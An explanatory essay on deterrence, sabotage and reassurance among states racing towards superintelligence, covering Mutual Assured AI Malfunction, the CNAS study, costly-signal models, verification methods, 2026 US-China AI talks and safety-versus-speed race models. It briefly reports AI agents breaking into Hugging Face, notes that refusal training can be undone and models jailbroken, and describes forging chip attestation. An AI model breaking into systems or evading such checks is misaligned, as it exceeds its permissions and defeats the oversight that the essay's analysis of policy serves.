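The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because neither would survive it.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that states may sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds, because they have reason to fear both possible outcomes. A government in a hurry to build superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger every country. If it kept control, it could threaten its rivals' survival. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain by starting. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, and that the AI powers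 are already in this position.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney interprets the proposal as predicting that countries will actually use force, from cyberattacks on data centres to strikes on computers and power supplies. Countries would never need to use force if the deterrent worked perfectly.

Suppose state A would gain 0.5 from a successful bid for superintelligence and lose 0.2 if state B stopped it. A does better not to try if B's chance of stopping it is above about 71%. But to stop a bid, B has to notice the project and then disable it. If B has an 80% chance of success at each step, it stops only 64% of bids, and A is tempted to try. If B has a 90% chance at each step, it stops 81%, and A holds back.

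These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much A expects to gain from success. If A expected to gain 2, because its lead would last for many years, B would have to stop about 91% of bids. A forecast that superintelligence will be very powerful therefore makes A harder to deter and B more eager to stop A.

### What would each side have to see?

A state that wants to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence has to recognize the bid while there is still time to sabotage it. A country can retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack, but it can no longer credibly threaten sabotage once its rival has a superintelligence that can protect itself.

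B would probably notice a very large project, since Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* estimates that training a single AI model could soon take up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. It would be harder for B to tell what the project was for, as Miles Brundage also warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. B might need spies inside the project to find out.

A has to know that B can find and disable its project, and has to recognize sabotage when it happens. James Fearon points out in the same collection that when a military system fails, its owner may not know whether to blame an enemy's cyberattack or an ordinary fault. If B sabotages a training run and A blames its own engineers, the project is delayed but A learns nothing about B's willingness to act.

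The two sides also need a similar idea of what counts as a bid for dominance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns that AGI may arrive gradually and in ways outsiders can't observe. B might then never see a single step worth fighting over, and later find A far ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors allow for milder responses, such as covert cyberattacks, which B could use against smaller steps.

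### Why the deterrent might fail

Sceptics include Delaney, who co-wrote a 2025 essay with Peter Wildeford titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could disable a rival's AI programme. A developer may be able to restore its software from backups and move the work to another data centre. Supporters can reply that a delay would still give B time to catch up or negotiate, and that B could attack again.

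Delays can also change who is ahead. Suppose A leads by three months and sabotage sets it back by six. B now leads by three months, and A has the same reason to sabotage B. If this continued, neither would gain a commanding lead, which is the proposal's goal. But every attack would risk retaliation and give the victim another reason to hide its next project.

The rival may also prefer to steal AI research rather than disrupt it. Karl Mueller suggests in the Kreps collection that China's leaders might let American companies reach AGI first, expecting China to be better at using it. This plan would fail if American companies improved their AI faster than China could copy it, which is what worries supporters of deterrence by sabotage.

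Mueller notes that even a state that already had AGI might attack its competitors to preserve its advantage.

He also explains why defences may not discourage sabotage. They normally deter an attacker by making failure likely, but a deniable cyberattack could carry so little risk that a state would try it even with a small chance of success. Rival states might therefore often sabotage each other's AI projects without either giving up its ambitions.

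### What the CNAS study says about strikes

The CNAS study considers a scenario in which AGI is imminent or already exists. It argues that the first country to build AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that Chinese developers, unlike those in Silicon Valley, do not treat it as their guiding goal.

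None of the nine recommendations CNAS lists for the study is to bomb anything, though some press accounts presented the study as a call for war. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributed the advice in its headline to the lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official. The closest recommendation is for the US government to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others are to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of the leading systems, prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and set up diplomatic channels on AI.

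Stokes discusses attacks as options in the body of the study. TechRadar quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", whereas missiles and bombs would be the most dangerous option. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, he writes that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal conduct short of war. Bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have not yet crossed with each other.

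Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes also wants Washington to start working out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures.

Whether a state would attack or sabotage a rival's AI project depends on how much it expects to lose by doing so. Suppose that stopping a real bid for superintelligence would be worth 1 to state B, and that any method B chose would work. If B expects to lose 0.1 through covert sabotage, sabotage is worthwhile whenever B thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the bid is real. If B expects to lose 0.8 through a missile strike, it has to be more than 80% sure. If the strike could lead to nuclear war and B's expected loss is above 1, the strike isn't worthwhile even if B is certain. A vague forecast that a rival may be close could therefore lead B to sabotage the project but not to strike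 it.

The Chinese press reacted angrily. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed the think tank's links to the American government and warned that officials might adopt the study's ideas. It also said the global digital order would collapse if countries could label one another's supercomputers and power grids as strategic threats. The news site Guancha reported that critics called the idea "extremely reckless", and objected to treating a hypothetical technology as a reason to attack China.

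Both outlets treated the study as advocating strikes. Global Times also presented Stokes's wish to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he wanted to influence policy, but he was comparing AI with how officials had once learned about nuclear weapons. Press commentary does not show what the Chinese government believes. But if Chinese leaders read the study as a forecast of American policy, they would have a reason to hide or protect their most advanced projects, which would make the tracking that CNAS recommends harder.

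### Reasons to expect restraint

In a 2025 article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND judged a war over AI to be unlikely. In his chapter in the Kreps collection, Mueller points out that for AI to lead to war, it would have to make leaders more interested in using force, and those leaders would then have to decide that an attack was worth the risk. Discussions of AI and war often concentrate on the first condition and neglect the second.

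Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. The researchers also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Better forecasting could weaken this restraint, because a warning would be harder to dismiss if it came from a system with a long record of accurate predictions.

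But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war. A government might take the same risk to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on others indefinitely. The danger would be greatest if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself faster and faster. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because factories there make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

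Fearon gives a more basic reason for restraint in the same collection. He argues that even a superintelligence would be unlikely to free its owner from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared rival, it would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. Even a near-perfect missile shield would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs into the country or send them by sea. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous for the United States to invade.

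If Fearon is right, B has less to fear from falling behind. In the two-year example in the previous section, B attacks because it expects to be so weak next year that a war would be worth only 0.1 to it. If its nuclear weapons instead guaranteed it half of next year's prize, however good A's AI became, peace would be worth up to 1.5 to B, compared with 1.3 for war, so B would not attack.

One reply to such arguments, cited by Rendall and colleagues, is that humans guessing what a superintelligence could do to nuclear forces may be like gorillas wondering how people might defeat them. Fearon answers that if we assume AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI work everywhere immediately, including our own.

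He accepts that AI could make nuclear forces seem less secure for a time. States might respond with costly and dangerous arms programmes, and in a serious crisis each might fear that the other was about to strike first. His argument is about what AI could actually do, so a leader who wrongly believed that a rival would soon be safe from retaliation might still attack.

### Would faster or more open development be safer?

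In her chapter, Sarah Kreps concludes that moving quickly to AGI could be safer, because she thinks the wait for it is more dangerous than its arrival. She compares the wait with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If both sides' AGI systems made similar predictions of how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, the two sides would be less likely to misunderstand each other.

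She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power developers use. She concedes that a state could be at a disadvantage if it was open about its progress while its rival stayed secretive.

A quick race would shorten the period of uncertainty but could also make the shift in power more sudden, which makes war more likely in Powell's model. Brundage adds that developers in a hurry take less care over safety.

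The contributors' forecasts differ widely. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and Mueller does not expect it before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Governments that disagreed this much would also disagree about whether they needed to consider an attack.

Delaney thinks war would probably become less likely if both sides knew more about the most advanced AI. But he is unsure, because a country that learned more about its rival's progress might become more alarmed. He thinks it more likely than not that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If so, learning more would calm a government whose rival was still far from superintelligence but frighten one whose rival was close.

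### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have faced similar decisions about nuclear weapons. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor that had not yet started up. Israeli leaders believed it would soon give Saddam Hussein the plutonium for a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later studied Iraqi sources and concluded that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had not yet launched a full weapons programme. After the attack, Hussein started a larger, secret programme that relied on enriched uranium.

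Defenders of the attack can argue that it bought time, because Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work ten years later. But the attack may also have made Hussein more determined to build a bomb, which would help explain the progress inspectors discovered after the war.

Such a strike can reduce the danger at first and increase it later. Suppose a country has a 30% chance of deciding to build a weapon, which would take five years. An attack delays the weapon by three years but makes the country certain to build it. The chance that it has the weapon after five years falls from 30% to zero, but the chance after eight years rises from 30% to 100%. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of what happened in Iraq.

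In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities. In August 1964 American intelligence analysts correctly identified the Chinese test site from photographs, but judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year. China tested its first bomb on 16 October. The analysts had thought China did not have enough material for a bomb, because they did not know how much uranium it had enriched.

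President Lyndon Johnson's advisers had decided in September not to attack without provocation. A State Department study had predicted that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power or make China much more aggressive. That prediction proved more accurate than the estimated date, and President Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it had highly enriched uranium that it could use for one. An early American military assessment estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. International inspectors could not confirm what had happened to about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.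 The United States and Iran were at war by the next year.

In all three cases, the other government's decisions were the hardest thing to forecast. Iraq and Iran had some of the means to make a weapon, but that did not show whether or when they would build one. Similarly, an AI system's count of a rival's chips would not show what the rival would decide to do with them.

None of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so Israel and the United States could attack Iraq and Iran at far less risk than the United States or China would face if it bombed the other's data centres.

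### Data centres in wartime

TechRadar mentions in passing that Iranian missile strikes on data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, an American cloud company, knocked American military systems offline. It gives no date, place or source, so this is weak evidence of either the damage or the military effects. Even if the account is correct, it does not show that Iran was trying to stop the United States from building more powerful AI.

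Mueller makes the same distinction about a possible war over Taiwan. Either China or the United States might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions, even if AI had not caused the war. David Deptula, a retired American general, argues that data infrastructure will be essential for connecting American missiles, aircraft, drones and missile defences (Fortune, 2026). Data centres could therefore become targets once a war has begun, because the more an army depends on them, the more its enemy gains by destroying them.

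States could prepare for such attacks without trying to win the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. If the United States expected to remain secure even after coming second, it would have less reason to attack the leader.

But resilience is expensive, and a country has to pay for most of it before knowing whether it will be attacked. Extra security and duplicate facilities could also slow its AI research. Mueller warns in his earlier chapter that partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker that cannot reach a data centre can target its power supply, software or staff.

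## Can a state that is about to lead reassure its rivals?

A state that is about to lead can partly reassure its rivals, but this gets harder as its lead looks more certain. It can promise not to abuse its lead, but once it is ahead, nobody may be able to punish it for breaking that promise. Inspections could make the promise more believable, though they can also reveal secrets that would help an attacker. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. This could prevent some misunderstandings, but it doesn't limit what either country could do with a lead.

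Supporters of deterrence by sabotage want rivals to stop a state from gaining a commanding lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask what the leading state could do to reassure its rivals. They imagine that the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI and wants to convince its rivals that it would not use this advantage to threaten their survival as states. They are not sure that AI could provide such an advantage, but rivals might attack anyway if they fear that it could.

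### Four ways to pay for a promise

Their appendix adapts models by Fearon and Powell. State A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B. A restrained A would gain nothing by dominating B, while an aggressive A would gain a lot, and only A knows which type it is. State A first sends a signal, such as a promise. B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B doesn't, A gets its advantage and chooses whether to dominate B.

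Suppose, for illustration, that state A is about to lead its rival B. War would give each side a payoff of -1. If A dominated B, B would get -5 and an aggressive A would get 3. If A left B alone, both would get 0. B therefore attacks if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that A will dominate it, because its expected payoff from waiting is then below -1.

| Type of cost | Example | When A bears the cost | Can it reassure B? |
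|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that A would be ashamed to break | Only if A dominates B | Yes, if the cost is at least 3 |
| Sunk cost | Research now on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | Now, whatever A does later | No |
| Instalment cost | Continued spending on that research | Later, whatever A does | No |
| Reducible cost | Assets deposited with a third party | Now, but A recovers them if it leaves B alone | Yes, if the deposit is worth at least 3 |

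Sunk costs can show that a state is resolved to fight, because a resolute state is more willing to bear them. They fail to reassure a rival here because the state with bad intentions is more willing to bear them. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of at most 1 to avoid a war that would leave it worse off by 1. An aggressive A would accept up to 4, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate B. Any sunk cost large enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

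Both kinds of A would make a promise with a penalty of 3 for breaking it, so B learns nothing about A's intentions. But even an aggressive A would gain nothing by breaking it, so B can safely hold back. If the penalty were only 2, an aggressive A would still gain 1 by breaking the promise, and B would be as worried as before.

A promise reveals A's intentions in one case. Suppose an aggressive A fears that B will catch up, and counts leaving its advantage unused as a loss of 1.5. If breaking the promise carried a penalty of 4.5, an aggressive A that made the promise would lose 1.5 whether it kept it or not. It would rather fight immediately and lose 1, so it refuses to promise. The refusal reveals that A is aggressive, and B attacks. A restrained A makes the promise, and B does not attack.

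### Promises that outlast the balance of power

A penalty that would restrain a state today may not restrain it once it is far stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose a state deposits assets worth 10% of its annual income, and AI then makes its economy ten times larger. The deposit is then worth only 1% of its income, while the gains from domination may have grown.

Concern for its reputation may not be enough to make a state keep its promises to rivals. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the reputational consequences would matter somewhat, but probably too little to make a promise credible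 by themselves.

Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The deposit would not need a return date. With a set date, an aggressive state could wait to get its assets back and then attack. The United States might still try to recapture the chips by force, but it would have to do so at the same time as it moved against its rival. Patell and Guest admit that the United States seems very unlikely to accept this today.

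Intentions can also change, which the paper calls the type shift problem. A new government may be more aggressive than the one that made the promise, or the same leaders may change their minds once domination is within reach. In the paper's model, B attacks if the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive is greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. That threshold is 20% in the example.

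This step also assumes that later leaders may value domination more, say at 6, because a penalty of 3 would still restrain any leader who valued it at 3. If such leaders have a 6% chance each year of taking over and staying in power, the total chance passes 20% in the fourth year. B may therefore distrust A's promise even if it is sure that A's present leaders are sincere.

Laws could make it harder for a state to act on a change of mind. Patell and Guest suggest giving Congress more control over the decision to attack first. But the wording would matter. A bill introduced in 2014 defined significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week, which might not cover an attack by automated weapons that was over in an hour. New rules for AI weapons could also make rivals fear that the United States was close to having them.

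### Giving up the option to dominate

Rivals would not need to trust a state if it could make itself unable to dominate them. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination, such as the ability to design revolutionary weapons, or that always refuse to use those abilities to dominate.

Nobody knows how to build an AI system that reliably refuses prohibited requests. Users have often persuaded models to do things their developers had tried to prevent, and someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A system that kept to its limits might also help design a successor without them. If it did ordinary scientific research, a government might turn the results into weapons, and limits broad enough to prevent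 that would also block much useful research.

A state that is about to lead could try to reassure its rivals by limiting what its weapons can do. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The owner would have a reason to trick its own shield into detecting an attack that had not happened, and an enemy would try to hide a real one. A weapon that switches itself off inside a rival's territory would be harder to trick, because it only has to detect its own location. But the rival would also need to know that the owner had no weapons without such limits.

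### Why a confident forecast makes reassurance harder

These measures look weak partly because, in the model, A is certain to gain a decisive advantage. Real governments are unsure whether AI can provide such an advantage, whether the United States would gain it, and whether the United States would use it to dominate them. Patell and Guest argue that this uncertainty makes reassurance much easier.

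Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that A would be the one to get it, and an 80% chance that A would then dominate B. The chance of all three is 24%, slightly above the 20% at which B attacks. A only has to persuade B to lower its 80% estimate to about 66%, which a few public commitments and legal changes might achieve.

Now suppose an AI advisor proves to both sides that A will get the advantage. The chance that A will dominate B jumps to 80%, and A has to bring it below 20% to prevent an attack, so the same modest measures are no longer enough. If the advisor instead shows that no such advantage is possible, A does not have to do anything.

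A forecast of how long the lead would last could help. If B expected to catch up within five years, A's promise would only have to hold for five years. A forecast of A's intentions could also help, but it would have to cover leaders who had not yet taken office and a situation no leader had faced.

The argument is theoretical, and there is little historical evidence to test it against. Patell and Guest point out that at times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. But the Soviet Union could have retaliated against an American attack, so it did not have to rely on American goodwill.

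The United States would also have to reassure rivals about companies its government does not run. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the company's abilities to American state power. A promise by the American government might therefore calm a rival only if it also covered private AI developers.

### Inspections that prove compliance and expose secrets

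A rival may want to check that a promise is being kept. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why states seldom allow such inspections. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government plan an attack. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough, the two sides keep arming, even though an agreement would save them both money.

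Suppose A would gain 0.3 by breaking an agreement undetected and lose 0.2 if inspectors caught it. It keeps the agreement only if the chance of being caught is above 60%. Suppose each 10-percentage-point increase in that chance exposes secrets whose loss sets A back 0.02, and A gains 0.1 from the agreement because it ends an arms race. With inspections thorough enough to prevent cheating, A would lose at least 0.12 in exposed secrets, more than the 0.1 it gains, so it refuses. If the inspectors could learn the same thing while seeing half as many secrets, the loss would fall to about 0.06 and A would accept.

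Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason to fear exposure. In January 1999, American officials admitted that American spies had worked under cover in United Nations inspection teams there.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about AI. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy. Inspectors could then visit its sites without seeing much else, and they say verification has succeeded under these conditions. They also think states that understood the dangers would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if they expected others to. If so, reliable inspections could be enough to prevent a race.

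This suits a government project better than it suits the present industry, because armed forces can use the same models as ordinary customers. An inspector in a company's data centre might see commercial secrets and military work in the same building. A treaty could require developers to keep military work elsewhere, but inspectors would then have to check that no advanced AI was trained at the closed military sites.

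Inspection methods that reveal only whether a state is complying would help more. The START nuclear arms treaty of 1991 is a precedent, since it let inspectors count the warheads on a missile while a cover hid their design.

### What could inspectors check now?

For AI, a rival would have to confirm that the systems it knew about lacked the forbidden abilities and that there were no advanced systems it didn't know about. Patell and Guest describe the technology for the first check as fairly new, and say the second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

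| Method | What it could show | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power supplies | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Trade and factory records | Roughly how many advanced chips a country has | In use |
| Tests by outside evaluators | What a model can do | In use at some companies, with their consent |
| Chips that certify what software they are running | Whether a data centre is running an approved program | On sale, but not secure against a hostile owner |
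| Spot checks of training records | Whether a developer trained a model as it claimed | Proposal |
| Chips that enforce agreed limits | That a system cannot exceed those limits | Proposal |

Cloud companies already sell access to chips that can certify what software they are running, so that customers can trust a computer they don't control. These certificates are much harder to trust when a government owns the building, because it has physical access to the servers. In 2025 university researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used such access to forge certificates with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

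The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed the spot checks in 2023. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training, on computers that both sides trusted and that kept the model secret, and see whether they got the same result. The chips that enforce limits are known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Their designers wrote in June 2025 that the technology might take several years to develop.

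A 2025 overview by Mauricio Baker and colleagues describes six separate ways to verify an AI agreement, including devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several of them at once. But in 2025 many of the technologies had not been built or seriously tested.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Afterwards the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI. China confirmed both but kept the term "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments were to hold their next exchange by November.

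The agreement left most details open. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer. Triolo said that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

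A channel like this could prevent a war from starting by mistake. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, a quick warning might stop China from treating it as an attack. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it came before China noticed the damage, or included something China could check, such as a way to identify and block the agent. Those details might reveal how the American system worked, a trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Triolo similarly expects the channel's survival to depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

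The dialogue could also make it easier to agree on inspections later. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would let the two governments describe what a model can do in the same terms, although neither has offered to let the other test its models.

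Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account included the principle that AI should stay under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower understanding that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

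United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next formal session of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether that session happened or what it achieved.

The Shenzhen understanding would do little to reassure a country that feared domination, because a human leader could still order it. The understanding would also be hard to check. Neither government has said whether an officer must approve every strike or only the whole operation, and outsiders could not tell whether an officer approved a strike or a machine chose it. Because nobody wrote the promise down, either side could break it with little damage to its reputation.

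Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected. The American government was therefore discussing the dangers of AI with China while trying to stay ahead of it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates cooperation. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, the same belief should make an attack less likely, because China has less to fear from a lead it expects to be temporary.

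## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Knowing a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what the rivals learn. They have less reason to rush if they learn that they are far apart, and more if they learn that they are level. Rushing could lead to a shared disaster even if the rivals never fight, because one of them might skip safety work to finish a powerful AI system first.

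### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

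A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 minus the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
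|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Both teams are safest when neither knows even its own capability. A team that learns it is weak will probably lose unless it cuts safety, so it takes more risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

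Learning the rival's capability as well raises the risk in the second row and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and capability matters less. Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result as a warning that information increases danger, but under their own formulas, secrecy is not always safer than openness.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. In the second row, five teams that did not know any team's capability would face a 60% chance of disaster instead of zero. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

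### Adding luck to the race

The best research team does not always finish first, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) added luck to the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. As before, two states have random capabilities and choose their safety, and the payoffs are unchanged. But a state whose performance (capability minus safety) is ahead by d now wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)).

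The number m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. If m is zero, luck alone decides the winner. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the earlier model, in which the better performer always wins.

In that extreme case, the formulas for each state's choice are simple. They use η for enmity, x for a state's own capability and Δ for the gap between the two states' capabilities.

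| What the states know | Safety they choose (never more than 1) |
|---|---|
| Neither state's capability | μ / 2η for both |
| Only their own capability | x / (1 + η) |
| Both capabilities | Δ / η for the leader, and 1 − η times as much for the laggard |

Suppose enmity is 0.9. One pair of states has capabilities of 1.2 and 1.1, and another has 0.9 and 0.1.

| Pair | Risk of disaster if each knows only its own capability | Risk if both know both |
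|---|---|---|
| Close: 1.2 and 1.1 | 37% | 89% |
| Distant: 0.9 and 0.1 | 53% | 11% |

In the close pair, openness forces the leader to cut safety. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the laggard could win by choosing just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.05 from letting the leader win. The leader has to lower its safety to about 0.11 before the laggard stops wanting to undercut it.

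In the distant pair, openness lets the leader slow down. Without openness, a leader with a capability of 0.9 has to allow for the possibility that its rival is just behind. Once it knows that the rival is at 0.1, it can choose a safety of 0.89 and still win.

If capabilities can range from 0 to 1.44, these two effects cancel in the extreme case, and the average risk is 49% with or without openness. Emery-Xu and colleagues used the same values of μ and η to study less decisive races and found that openness is safer than secrecy when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When m is 6, a competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

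Openness becomes safer as luck matters more, because level rivals respond strongly to luck. The payoffs imply that two exactly level states which know they are level both choose a safety of 2 / (m × η), up to a maximum of 1, where η is enmity and a lower m means that luck matters more. At an enmity of 0.9, their risk of disaster is 89% if m is 20, 56% if m is 5 and zero if m is 2. The risk falls because cutting safety gains them less when luck matters more. A state that does not know its rival's capability changes its behaviour more slowly, because it may not be in a close race.

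In this model, states that know only their own capability are never safer than states that know neither their own nor their rival's. An AI advisor that helped a government assess its own programme but not its rival's could therefore make a race more dangerous.

Enmity always gives rivals a reason to take less care. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. States also take less care if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state then bears the full burden of its precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

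### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40.

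Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly disclosing its capabilities. But that would have exposed the weakness Khrushchev was trying to hide. The case also fits the model only loosely, because it concerns the number of missiles each side built more than the safety of a new technology.

The space race is a better example of openness causing haste. President Dwight Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried. A launch failed in December, and its first satellite reached orbit in January. The two countries were close in the race, and a public success made the one behind speed up. These cases show how the theory could work, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to test it.

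### When a laggard gambles

States in these models choose a level of safety once, but real states can also wait until they understand a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, analyses when a state will use a risky technology instead of waiting.

A laggard gambles if it is hostile to the leader and capable enough to have a real chance of winning. Suppose a capable laggard has a 10% chance of winning if it waits. If it gambles, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A weak laggard has a 5% chance of winning if it waits and a 10% chance if it gambles, with the same 30% risk of disaster. In all other cases the leader wins safely.

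| Laggard | Enmity | Value of waiting | Value of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Capable | 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Weak | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

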